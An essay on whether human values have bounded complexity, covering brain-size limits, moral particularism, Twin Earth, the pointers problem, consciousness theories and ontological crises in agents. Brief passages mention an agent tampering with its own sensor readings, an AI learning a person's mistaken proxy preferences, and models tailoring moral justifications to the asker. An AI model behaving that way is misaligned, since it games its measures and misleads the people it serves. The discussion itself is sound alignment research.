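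People's values are partly heritable, but this doesn't establish how much information those values contain. Genes might make one person more fearful than another, or quicker to enjoy company, without specifying what the person will fear or whose company they will enjoy. The inherited part of human values could then contain fairly little information, but working out an adult's values would also require knowing what the adult had lived through.

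### How many dimensions judgements use

Psychologists have asked how many separate qualities, or dimensions, they need to score objects on to predict people's judgements about them. In a 2020 study by Martin Hebart and colleagues, people saw pictures of three objects at a time and chose the odd one out. Hebart's team used about 1.5 million choices among 1,854 objects to build a model with 49 dimensions, most of which were easy to name, such as being an animal, being food or being made of metal. The model predicted about 65% of the choices, compared with a third for guessing. People disagree too often for any model to have got much more than 67%. In 2023, the team found 66 dimensions using 4.7 million choices.

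In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues gave the same task to a language model and to a multimodal model, which can process images as well as text. They summarised the models' answers with 66 dimensions too, and many of these closely resembled the human ones. This suggests that the dimensions are probably not unique to human brains, although the models' answers are hardly independent evidence because the models were trained on what people write and photograph.

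Two other studies measure something closer to value than similarity. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between gambles in almost 10,000 different problems. Neural networks free to find any pattern predicted these choices better than the classic theories did, but a much simpler model did almost as well. It mixed two ways of valuing money with two ways of weighing probabilities, and let the mixture depend on the problem.

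Mayank Agrawal and colleagues (2020) studied about 10 million answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable accident. They trained a neural network on the answers and compared it with a simple model that gave each type of character a weight and added up the weights. Where the two disagreed most, the researchers looked for the missing principle and added it to the simple model. For instance, people favoured humans over animals more strongly than the summed weights implied. After several rounds, the simple model predicted almost as well as the network.

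These results suggest that a few dozen numbers can account for much of how people choose, but this is partly because of how the experiments were designed. A gamble consists only of amounts of money and probabilities, and the Moral Machine has about twenty types of character, none of them someone the participant knows. The models also mostly describe an average over many participants, which hides any one person's special attachments. And Hebart's number rose with more data, so it may rise above 66.

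Recordings of brain activity point the other way. Raj Magesh Gauthaman, Brice Ménard and Michael Bonner (2024) analysed scans of people who had looked at thousands of photographs. They ranked the dimensions of activity in the visual cortex by how much of the variation each explained. The variation explained fell steadily over thousands of dimensions, a pattern called scale-free, with no point after which the rest were just noise. Different people's brains also shared many of the dimensions that explained less. If the second dimension explained half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on up to the ten-thousandth, the first 66 would account for only about half of the total.

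The visual cortex represents what a person sees, and much of that makes no difference to what they want. A shopper can perceive thousands of details of an apple and care about only a few. This probably explains most of the gap between the two sets of results. But dimensions that explain a tiny share of the variation among all images can still matter a great deal. A parent's own child may differ from the child next door along such dimensions, and most parents care about that difference more than almost any other.

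Counting dimensions also leaves out the bits needed to specify each one. For example, a single number can represent how animal-like something is, but the rule for computing that number from a picture may be very long. So the studies are evidence that people's preferences are fairly simple once the concepts are given, but they don't measure how complex the concepts are.

### Do relevant values multiply without limit?

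Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, seems to deny any limit. He defines values as systematic preferences, or criteria for judging some options better than others, and writes that once people start to reflect on them, the number of relevant values "tends to multiply without limit". A shopper might begin with a product's safety, beauty and effect on the environment, then think of its price, reliability and bulk, how hard it is to get, and whether the seller deserves support. Heylighen argues that even with a fixed list of 24 criteria, nobody could score each option exactly or say how much each criterion should count, and that the criteria might not combine by simple addition.

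An endless list can have a short description, as the list of even numbers does. If a shopper can always think of one more criterion, it is because her brain produces one when she considers the product from a new angle, and the counting argument already covers whatever her brain would produce. In Heylighen's own example, a weight for each of the 24 criteria and a correction for each of the 276 pairs would make 300 numbers, or only about 3,000 bits at ten bits each. More complicated interactions would take more, but a shopper can't have a separate opinion about each of the 16.8 million possible combinations of met and unmet criteria.

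Heylighen also calls it impossible to have a complete utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is. He argues that real decisions involve so many interacting variables that no physical computer could work through all the outcomes. This is true, and it makes the best outcome hard to find, but the goal can still be easy to state, as it is in Go.

Heylighen is more convincing when he says that people are unaware of most of the values they rely on. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot that he also wanted to eat. People asked to list their values will leave some out in the same way, even if the complete list would be short. Heylighen also thinks that large language models absorb human values from text without anyone spelling them out. Such a model is a file of finite size, so if he is right, a finite description can capture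 at least a good part of what people value.

### Other people, libraries and laws

Separate descriptions of eight billion people, at 23 billion bits each, would come to about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits. Describing everyone together would take fewer, because people have so much in common. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* argues that human brains are more alike than different, so describing one person given another takes relatively little information. This is clearest for the genome. A typical person differs from a standard reference genome at four or five million places, and listing these would take about 150 million bits, a fortieth of what the whole genome would take. Experience is harder to compress, though people who grow up with the same language, schools and festivals share much of that too.

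People also rely on information that no brain contains. Someone who keeps kosher may want to follow rules whose written discussion fills many shelves, and may ask a rabbi about a doubtful case. Her choices depend on those books, although she has read few of them. The counting argument still works if the program receives the library as an input:

*K*(choices | library) ≤ *K*(brain) + *C*

Without that input, the limit must also include the library. Ten million books of a million characters each, at one bit per character, contain 10<sup>13</sup> bits, about 400 times the estimate for one person. Someone describing her values to a machine doesn't have to supply all of this information, because the books already exist. She needs to specify that she wants to keep the rules and where the machine can find them.

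## What the learning of moral words shows

The size of the brain limits how complex a person's values can be, however they acquired them. Philosophers have a separate argument for a limit, based on how people learn words such as "right" and "cruel". A child hears these words used for a limited number of cases and then applies them to new ones, mostly as other people do. This would be hard to explain if the cases had nothing in common.

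### Learning an infinite language

English has infinitely many sentences, since anyone can make a longer one by putting "Tom thinks that" in front, so nobody learns them one at a time. Donald Davidson notes in *Truth and Meaning* that most philosophers of language accept that the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words. Otherwise, we couldn't explain how a speaker with finitely many words and rules understands the language.

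In an earlier paper, "Theories of Meaning and Learnable Languages" (1965), Davidson turned this into a test for theories of meaning. A semantic primitive is an expression whose meaning a speaker can't work out from the meanings of other expressions. Davidson argued that a learnable language can have only finitely many primitives, because with infinitely many, a speaker could never learn enough to understand every sentence. Suppose "believes that snow is white" were one long word with no meaningful parts. Someone who knew this word and what "grass is green" meant would still have to learn "believes that grass is green" separately, and there is no limit to what people can believe.

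*Davidson on learnable languages* (Mind, 1978) argued that Davidson had not shown that we need a theory with a finite base of primitives to explain how people learn languages. But the part of his argument that bears on values is the more modest claim that a finite learner can't pick up infinitely many unrelated items one by one, whether they are words or preferences.

This limits the number of primitives but not how complicated each one is. A language whose only word was "cruel" could still be impossible to learn if the word applied to things without any pattern. Showing that the meaning of "cruel" has limited complexity therefore requires an argument about single words.

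### The patterns argument

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, who all worked in Canberra, supplied one in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. It has four premises:

1. People learn a moral word from a finite number of cases.
2. They can then apply it to new cases, and they largely agree about them.
3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common, which learners have picked up.
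4. Moral words apply to things because of what those things are like in other respects, so it must be possible to describe the common feature in non-moral terms.

If the premises are true, some pattern that can be described in non-moral terms covers every case of cruelty. A non-moral description here is one that avoids words such as "cruel" or "wrong". It need not be physical, and may mention pain, intentions and promises.

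To support the fourth premise, Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe someone who learns that a promise has been broken and judges that breaking it was wrong. She then learns that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and decides it was right. Later, she hears that many more people died as a result, and returns to her first opinion. At each stage, she changes her mind because she learns a plain fact about what happened.

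The second premise is compatible with people's disagreements about abortion and eating meat, because such hard cases are a small share of the total. Hardly anyone needs to discuss whether it is cruel to burn a cat for fun. If verdicts on new cases were coin tosses, two people would agree on twenty in a row only about once in a million tries.

The third premise is more controversial. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games have no feature common to all of them, only overlapping similarities, like those between members of a family. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) reports Jackson, Pettit and Smith's reply that games still share an either-or feature. If some games are competitive, others are playful and the rest follow odd rules, then every game is competitive or playful or follows odd rules. They allow that such a pattern may be enormously complex.

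Tsu presents several replies. The philosopher Jay Garfield objected that people could learn only a short, clear pattern, which someone should have written down by now. This assumes that people learn patterns by learning statements of them, but they don't learn faces or accents that way. Another comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. She concluded that they learn what typical birds are like, not what all birds share. A third appeals to work by John Horty on rules of thumb with exceptions, such as "birds fly", which people stop applying to a bird when they hear that it is a penguin.

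Neither Rosch's nor Horty's account makes the description endless, though both may well be right about how people think. A typical bird, a measure of similarity and a cutoff together form a rule that a program could follow. So does a finite list of rules of thumb, if it also specifies which rule takes priority when two conflict.

### A promise at knifepoint

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of the view may be that the rationality of moral thought does not depend on moral principles, even if some exist. On this view, principles are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need.

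Suppose a robber holds a knife to a man's throat and makes him promise to bring £500 the next day. Usually, a promise to pay is a reason to pay. Most people would say that this promise is no reason at all. If the robber makes his living from such promises, the promise may even be a reason not to pay.

This kind of variation does not by itself make a pattern complicated. Many staircases have a light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom. Moving the top switch up turns the light on if the bottom switch is down, and off if the bottom switch is up. Neither switch has a constant effect, but the rule is short. The light is on when the switches are in different positions. Morality could also follow a simple rule, even if Dancy is right about reasons.

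The rule for promises is hard to write without moral words, which the description was supposed to avoid. "Keep your promises unless you made them under threat" correctly excuses someone who made a promise to a robber. But it also excuses a defeated country that signed a peace treaty because its enemy threatened to go on bombing it, and most people think the country should respect the treaty. It even excuses a tenant who promised to pay his overdue rent because the landlord threatened to sue him, and he should pay too. The obvious repair is to say that only wrongful threats cancel a promise, but "wrongful" is itself a moral word.

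Defenders of the "shapelessness" thesis expect every such attempt to end the same way, because they hold that the things a moral word applies to have no unity that someone could see without using moral concepts. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes Margaret Little's example of cruelty. It may be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt or to leave a person off the guest list by mistake, but a painful spinal tap is not cruel. Little sees no way of saying what the first three have in common without the concept of cruelty. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who thinks words like "cruel" can't be split into a description and an evaluation is committed to both shapelessness and particularism.

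Väyrynen points out that the evidence is weaker than it looks, because people would also fail to find the pattern if it were merely too complex to put into words. Nobody has managed to define "horse" or "red" in independent terms either, so the failure is not specific to values. The strongest conclusion he has seen anyone openly defend is that moral concepts might be shapeless for all we know, and he replies that they might not be.

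### Why supervenience isn't enough

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that morality supervenes on the non-moral facts, meaning that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If *N*(*a*) is the complete non-moral description of a case *a*, and *M*(*a*) is the moral verdict on it, then

if *N*(*a*) = *N*(*b*), then *M*(*a*) = *M*(*b*)

This might seem to guarantee the description that Jackson, Pettit and Smith want, because one could list every possible case in full physical detail and write "cruel" or "not cruel" beside each one.

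The guarantee is almost useless. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no facts settle whether an act is cruel. Any table that gives one verdict for each of the million or so combinations satisfies supervenience, even if someone filled it in by tossing a coin. A child who had memorised half a million rows of a table filled in that way could only guess at the rest.

If there are infinitely many possible cases, the table never ends and may have no finite description. Every program is a finite string, so we can number all the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the infinite tables of yes-or-no verdicts can't be numbered this way, because there are too many of them. Almost all of these tables therefore have no program that prints them. John McDowell made a similar point without the mathematics, in a later paper than the one on virtue discussed below. He argued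 that however long the list of cases, there may be no way to group them using only the terms in which the list describes them, so someone who knew only those terms might be unable to go on to new cases.

The evidence for a finite pattern therefore comes from people's ability to apply moral words to new cases, not from supervenience. Tsu doubts that even this ability shows much. People consistently apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. He accepts that both are "jadeite or nephrite", but considers this a trivial unity that nobody wanted to deny.

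Describing jade as "jadeite or nephrite" doesn't show that all jade has the same nature, but it is a complete description in three words. An either-or list of infinitely many unrelated items would have no end. Cruel acts could therefore lack any deep similarity, as the shapelessness thesis requires, and still have a finite description.

Some philosophers reject supervenience altogether. In the 2023 draft *The Truth in 'The Truth in Particularism'*, Roberts defends the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's argument that people have no reason to believe in supervenience, because it explains nothing. If Raz is right, two acts could be alike in every other respect and yet only one be cruel, so even an endless list of physical cases would not settle which acts are cruel. The effect on what people care about would be much smaller because, whatever cruelty itself depends on, a person's judgements about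 it depend on what reaches their brain and what the brain does with it.

### McDowell and the sparse lesson

McDowell (1979) did more than any other philosopher to popularise the idea that morality can't be written down as rules. In *Virtue and Reason*, he argued that if people tried to reduce their idea of virtue to rules, cases would always turn up in which applying the rules mechanically struck them as wrong. This could happen even if they hadn't changed their minds, because in his view what they thought had never fitted into a formula.

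His main example is kindness, which he describes as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. It can't be a simple tendency to spare people's feelings, because sometimes another person's rights matter more, and a kind person has to notice this. Similarly, someone may miss a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble because she sees the friend's trouble as the important fact about that evening. A ranking of friends above parties would not explain her choice, since on another evening it might be right to go to the party.

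Like Jackson, Pettit and Smith, McDowell starts from the observation that a pupil who sees a few cases and hears some talk about them can then judge new cases on her own. The other three infer that she has found a pattern in the cases. McDowell thinks such a pattern would only make her success more puzzling, because she would have to guess a universal formula that her teachers could not state.

He supports this with an example from Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The ordinary rule for the *n*th number is 2*n*. The pupil's rule might be 2*n* for the first 500 numbers and 4*n* − 1,000 after that. Both rules fit the 500 numbers the teacher has checked, so those examples alone can't determine which rule the pupil has learned.

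According to McDowell, pupils usually apply what they have learned correctly to new cases because they share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers. He quotes Stanley Cavell, who lists shared interests, feelings and senses of humour, and shared ideas of what is outrageous and which things are similar. Most children find it natural to write 1,002 after 1,000 when adding 2, and to see teasing and kicking as alike.

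This explains well how such short lessons can work, and it fits the idea of conditional complexity. A hundred cases that a parent labels "cruel" or "not cruel" carry at most 100 bits in total. If a complete rule for recognising cruelty took a million bits, at least 999,900 would have to come from somewhere else, such as the child's genes, her other experiences or the talk that goes with the examples. So *K*(cruelty | a human child) can be small enough to teach in an afternoon even if *K*(cruelty) is very large.

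The patterns argument is therefore weaker than it first appears. The shortness of the lessons limits only what the lessons add, and what the learner brings to them could be much more complex. The total is still finite because learners are finite, but this is the same limit that the size of the brain already sets.

McDowell can accept that limit. He allows that a physiological mechanism might explain why someone will not suddenly switch to 1,004, though not what it is to follow the rule. He does deny that people reach their verdicts by applying a formula that could be stated in advance. But a program that simulated a person's brain would produce the person's verdicts without being such a formula. It would also reproduce the person's errors. McDowell thinks of virtue as getting things right, so a limit on people's verdicts might not be a limit on the moral facts.

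Tsu develops McDowell's view with an example from China, where people may regard an elderly man who dances in colourful clothes for his aged parents as showing filial piety. A foreigner could watch many such dances, and notice everything they had in common, without seeing why they were pious. On this view, pious acts belong together because of how people respond to them. A full description of filial piety would therefore have to cover the people who call the dances pious as well as the dances. This does not make the description endless, but it could be much longer than anyone looking only at the dances would expect.

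### Patterns that nobody can state

Artificial neural networks suggest a position between the two sides. A network that learns from examples becomes a long list of numbers that determine its answer to any new case. A computer can apply this finite list mechanically, but nobody can find a moral principle by reading it. *The Rise of Particulars* (2024) argues that such models often keep more of the complex patterns in their training data than a human mind can grasp. If a network could match people's judgements about cruelty, Jackson, Pettit and Smith would be right that there is a pattern, and McDowell would be right that nobody can write it down as a code of conduct.

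Philosophers tried this on a small scale before large language models existed. In *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), Marcello Guarini trained a network to classify moral situations and found that it arranged them in a space by similarity. He concluded that interpreting the network's workings as entirely holistic was a mistake, and that standards that count for or against an act without settling the matter help make sense of those workings. So a network trained only on cases may still contain something like principles.

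Graff (2024) doubts that learning from examples can give a machine full moral competence. Machines lack the way of life that leads people to generalise from examples as other people do, so they may pick up a different pattern that fits the same cases, like the pupil who writes 1,004. He also draws on Martha Nussbaum's point that a friendship can matter because of an unrepeatable shared history, which no general rule could mention. A robot nurse deciding whether to tell a patient's family about his condition would need to consider, among other things, whether they are overbearing, and families can be overbearing in countless ways.

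Nussbaum's point is a problem for short lists of general rules but not for finite descriptions. A program can take the history of a particular friendship as input, just as a judge hears the facts of a case. Graff's worry about wrong generalisation is more serious, and the evidence on it is mixed.

In favour of machines, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people have rated language models' moral advice at least as highly as that of professional ethicists. It also cites work in which researchers could detect categories such as fairness by taking a simple weighted sum of the models' internal activity, although nobody had set out to teach the models those categories. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Reblitz-Richardson in which the same kind of test could tell moral from neutral content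 in the first layer of the model OLMo-2, though this is much easier than telling cruelty from kindness.

On the other side, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites findings that models apply their stated principles inconsistently and adapt their moral justifications to who seems to be asking. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difficulty of generalising with the task of naming the value at stake in a situation, such as fairness when someone reminds a colleague to pay for the car he crashed into. The paper contrasts this task with judging whether a text is positive or negative, which depends more directly on what the words mean. But the illustration used BERT, a 2018 model that is tiny by present standards, so it is weak evidence about what networks can learn.

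Language models are also not quite the outsiders described in the shapelessness thesis, because they learn from an enormous amount of text in which people call things cruel, excuse them and argue about them. Roberts thought it implausible that an outsider could learn to mimic people's use of a moral concept without engaging with their evaluations. A model trained on millions of those evaluations is not a clear counterexample, but it does show that a system can store much of how people use moral concepts as numbers without taking part in the practice.

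A description of this kind may be very long. A short program could reproduce AlphaZero's networks, but a language model depends on the text it learned from, and nobody knows how to generate that text from a few rules. The description also applies to sentences, not to physical states. In an input such as "she teased a sensitive child", a person has already described a vast number of moving atoms as a girl, a child and some teasing. A machine that started from the atoms would need a further rule for finding these things, and that rule might be longer than everything the model has learned about cruelty.

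This is compatible with Q Home's claim, which is about the behavior of the things people care about, not the rules for identifying them. A child can usually see that someone is being cruel to a dog, and when it stops, years before she can say anything useful about what cruelty is.

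## Caring about things whose nature is unknown

People wore diamonds for centuries before anyone knew they were made of carbon. A woman who owned one in 1750 knew that it was hard, clear and expensive, but not what it was made of. If its structure had turned out to be extremely complicated, she would have cared about something extremely complicated, even though her thoughts about it were simple. This is the most serious challenge to the idea that the things people care about are bounded in complexity. The size of the brain limits how complicated a person's thoughts can be, but most of the things people think about are outside the brain, so its size doesn't limit the complexity of those things.

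### Twin Earth

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Hilary Putnam (1975) imagined Twin Earth, a distant planet almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is not H<sub>2</sub>O. It has a "very long and complicated" chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam imagined that Oscar, a man living on Earth at that time, had a double on Twin Earth with exactly the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" still referred to H<sub>2</sub>O and his double's to XYZ, so what is in a speaker's head does not determine what their words refer to.

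Putnam's reason is that when Oscar points to a glass and calls its contents water, he means whatever is the same liquid as most of what he and his neighbours call water. Finding out which liquids are the same may take a long scientific investigation, and later research can overturn the answer. Other philosophers soon extended the argument from words to beliefs and desires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* explains. On this view, when Oscar is thirsty he wants a liquid with three atoms in each molecule, while his thirsty double wants a different liquid, whose formula could be as long as we like.

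What the two men share is a short rule, something like "the same liquid as this". The rule is in their heads, and their surroundings do the rest. So the limit that comes from the size of the brain still applies in a weaker form:

*K*(what a person wants | the person's surroundings) ≤ *K*(brain) + *C*

Here *C* is the length of a general procedure for working out what a brain's thoughts refer to in given surroundings. Without the surroundings as an input, there is no limit, because XYZ could be arbitrarily complicated. The same was true of the person who keeps kosher, whose choices depend on books she has not read.

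The surroundings that determine what a person means include other people. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and had the same concept of both. Yet if he had ordered an elm for his garden and the nursery had delivered a beech, he would not have got what he asked for, because what he meant by "elm" depends on people who know about trees. The philosopher Tyler Burge made a similar point about a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, and the man will accept this when a doctor tells him, so he must have been thinking about the same disease as the doctor all along.

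The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections to these arguments: Tim Crane thought Burge had credited the man with a concept he lacked, and other critics distrust intuitions about such cases because those intuitions vary between cultures. For values, though, one can ask people whether they would mind a substitute. Oscar might not care if someone filled his well with XYZ, since he only wants something to drink, but the owner of the diamond would care very much if it were replaced with a perfect fake. So only some values depend on the hidden nature of things.

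Twin Earth barely weakens Q Home's claim that the variables people care about behave simply. XYZ pours, freezes and dries up much as water does. Even whether a jug holds water or XYZ has only two possible answers, and the answer stays the same until someone refills the jug. But nobody in 1750 could have found out which liquid the jug held, so people can care about a variable that behaves simply but that they have no means of observing.

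### The pointers problem

Putnam's example assumes that the word refers to a real liquid. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked what happens when a word may not refer to anything real.

Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. He would hate this, but he probably wouldn't notice it in the pictures, so he would rank that world as high as a similar one without the genocide. If a picture does show mass graves, he ranks the world low, and the AI may conclude that he wants genocides to stay out of the news.

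The lesson that the AI should pursue what he cares about, and not his estimate of it, assumes that there is a fact his estimate could get wrong. Suppose he wants ghosts to be happy, and believing that they are happy isn't enough for him. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the AI should do for him.

To show where the difficulty comes from, Wentworth treats a person as an ideal reasoner who chooses whichever action gives the highest value of

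E[*u*(*X*)]

where *X* stands for all the variables in the person's own model of the world, *u* is the person's utility function, which scores each combination of their values, and E is the average over what the person considers likely. Almost everything in *X* is latent, including trees, cars and other people.

Such a person can care about things she will never know or even think about. To choose between two actions, she only needs to work out how *u* would change with the few variables her action affects. She can therefore value the happiness of a stranger on another continent without thinking about him. But if nothing she does affects the stranger, her everyday choices give no evidence of how much she values his happiness.

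An AI that wants to help her will make her mistakes if it uses her model of the world. If it uses a better model, that model may not contain the variables that *u* depends on. Wentworth calls the task of finding which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and of defining "correspond", the pointers problem. A solution would be the procedure whose length is *C* in the formula above. If any finite procedure solves the problem, the limit holds, but nobody knows how to write one down.

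Wentworth thinks the problem may be solvable for some variables. Trees, for example, are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

### Learning that there are no ghosts

Suppose a woman lights incense every evening to keep the ghosts of her grandparents content, and then becomes convinced that there are no ghosts. She might stop, or she might carry on because the ritual honours her grandparents or brings the family together. If she had also kept her promises because she thought the ghosts were watching, she might feel lost for a while and distrust her own first reactions.

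A ghost that doesn't exist has no physical structure, but we can still ask how complex the woman's idea of ghosts is. That idea is fairly simple, since her ghosts have moods and grudges as living people do.

Her reaction is also bounded in complexity. Learning that there are no ghosts is one of the situations she could meet, so a program that simulated her brain would produce whatever she did next. But she might later regret what she did, and a helper could not determine from a complete record of her reactions whether to respect her first response or the one she would reach after a year of thought.

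Philosophers call a version of this case Dry Earth. Paul Boghossian imagined a planet whose people are under the illusion that a clear liquid fills their lakes and flows from their taps. He argued that anyone who agrees with Putnam has to say something implausible about what these people are thinking of. Putnam had partly allowed for such cases. He held that a person who points to a glass of "water" assumes it contains the usual liquid, and that a series of fallback conditions applies if it doesn't. The woman may also have fallbacks, such as "or else whatever would have pleased them when they were alive". If these are already in her head, they don't raise the limit. If she has to invent them, there may be no definite answer to what she valued before.

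### Friends who can always surprise you

A different objection is that people care about things that certainly exist but that nobody can fully understand. In the discussion under *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, TsviBT wrote that a friend is another mind that "can always surprise you", and that this is part of the point of friendship. Fun similarly depends on things a person has not yet understood, so what is fun changes as understanding grows.

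TsviBT worked out the idea behind this in *Provisionality* (2023), which calls an idea provisional if it makes sense to treat it as open to revision. The concept of a mathematical function was provisional for a long time, because mathematicians kept widening it while preserving much of its character. An idea is *essentially provisional* if it is open to revision by its nature. This can happen when a thing becomes more complex as the mind that studies it grows. A person's understanding of her own mind is an example, since whatever she learns about her mind becomes part of it. Friendship may be another, because friends change as they get to know each other.

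In *human wanting* (2023), TsviBT describes human wanting in general as provisional. TsviBT infers that an AI must let people correct it in every respect, and that, after warning them, it should accept even a correction that would make it impossible to correct later.

Q Home replies that people care only about the comprehensible properties of incomprehensible things. This reply relies on a comparison between a friend and a pseudorandom number generator. Wanting the generator to be in a particular state, or to work in a particular way, might be an incomprehensible goal. But a player could also want the generator to keep its current algorithm, whatever that is, and anyone can understand this goal.

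The reply works for much of what people want for their friends. A man can want his friend to be alive, safe and free to make up her own mind without knowing how her mind works. He can also want her to be the same person, not an impostor who imitates his friend perfectly. Whether she is the same person hardly ever changes, so this variable behaves very simply, even if the facts that make her that person are extremely complicated.

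The comparison does not hold for change. Someone who wants a generator to keep its algorithm can save a copy of the code and compare the generator's code with it a year later. But few people want a friend to stay exactly the same. The man wants her to learn new things and get over her grief, but not to suffer brain damage or fall under the control of a cult. All of these change her brain, so "keep it as it is, whatever it is" does not separate the good changes from the bad ones. He can easily judge the extreme cases, but in cases between persuasion and manipulation, the right judgement may depend on details of her thinking that he does not understand.

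Q Home's reply also has a drawback, because a phrase such as "whatever it is" can refer to something of any complexity, just as "the same liquid as this" can. If having such a phrase is enough for comprehension, the principle limits what a person must have in mind to care about a thing, but not how complex the thing itself can be.

TsviBT objected that Q Home was talking about short-term implementations of values, not values themselves. Q Home answered that TsviBT's definition of "value" demanded more than was needed to keep an AI from doing harm, and that comprehension also significantly limits values in this stronger sense. The dispute is partly about what "value" means. But a man who wants his friend to keep surprising him wants this now, so the value exists under either definition.

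### Consciousness

Consciousness is harder still, because people care deeply about it but disagree about what it is. Most people want their friends to feel happy as well as look happy. If a friend kept smiling and talking but stopped having experiences, that would be a terrible loss, even if nobody noticed. The complexity of what was lost would depend on which theory of consciousness is true.

According to integrated information theory, an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) describes how to find this structure. One starts with a system of units, such as nerve cells, and the probability of each next state given the present one. For every set of units, one then measures how much of the set's causal power over itself would disappear if it were split at its weakest point. This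 quantity is the set's integrated information. A set is conscious if it has more integrated information than any set that overlaps it. Finally, one lists the causes and effects that each group of units within the set specifies (distinctions) and the ways these overlap (relations). Together, the distinctions and relations make up the quality of the experience.

These structures are enormous. Ten units form 1,023 groups, each of which could supply a distinction. If a relation can link any number of distinctions, there could be about 10<sup>308</sup> relations. Nobody could carry out the calculation for a whole brain. But a program containing the theory's formulas and the units' probabilities could generate the whole structure if it ran for an extremely long time. So if the theory is true and the units are nerve cells, an experience has great logical depth, but its Kolmogorov complexity is not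 much greater than the brain's.

The units might be smaller. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi held that every experience has a particular grain in space and time, and Albantakis and colleagues would ideally start from the smallest units that anyone can observe and manipulate. To be certain of the right grain, a scientist might have to compare nerve cells with molecules and whatever lies below them. Complicated physics could then matter to whether a friend is conscious, even if it never affected anything she did.

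The theory also starts from experience instead of behaviour, so two systems could behave alike while only one was conscious. For people and dogs, this hardly affects Q Home's claim. They are conscious while awake and lose consciousness in dreamless sleep, a simple pattern that anyone can follow. For beings very unlike us, behaviour might be no guide at all to whether they are conscious.

The view of the physicist Roger Penrose, which he developed into a full theory with the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, is a greater threat to the bound. Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* that in this theory, consciousness arises from a series of quantum events in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside nerve cells. According to the theory, these events are not computable, which means that no program could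 reproduce them, however long it ran.

On Penrose's view, the rule that separates conscious systems from unconscious ones might have no Kolmogorov complexity, because no program would get every case right. The limit on the complexity of people's choices would also be in doubt, since it assumes that a program can simulate a brain. If non-computable events affected what people chose, describing their choices might require listing them one by one.

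Even so, something can be easy to define but impossible to compute. Whether a program will eventually stop is a question that takes one sentence to state, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can compute the answer for every program. Whether a friend is conscious could be like this. If we gave the simulator a device that performed the non-computable step, much as we gave an earlier program a library, the old limit would apply again. Penrose's view would therefore rule out a finite description in terms of ordinary programs, but not one that can refer to the physics.

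The case for the view is weak. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* notes that Penrose relies on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a program to list, leaves some truths unproved. Penrose thinks that mathematicians can see such truths and so must be doing more than computing. But to see the truth that their own reasoning leaves unproved, they would have to know that their reasoning is consistent, and it may not be. Quantum states in microtubules may also be too brief to affect thought. Gassab and colleagues report Max Tegmark's estimate that they would last only about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds in the warm brain. Hameroff and others calculated a much longer time, but *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, which defends the theory, concedes that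 the necessary entanglement between neurons "has yet to be proven".

### Carrying a goal into a new model

Some researchers have looked for a mathematical way to preserve values when someone's picture of the world changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. He rejects defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which would avoid the crisis, because the agent might then tamper with the readings instead of changing the room.

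De Blanc's solution is to translate each state in the new model into states in the old one and score the result with the old utility function. If *U* is the old utility function and *f* is the translation, the utility of a new state *s* is *U*(*f*(*s*)). If the translation is uncertain, it gives a probability for each old state, and the agent averages the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

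To find *f*, de Blanc also looks for a translation *g* in the other direction, and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict what an action will do according to the new model. It could translate the present state into the old model, work out the effect there, and translate back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc chooses the *f* and *g* that minimise

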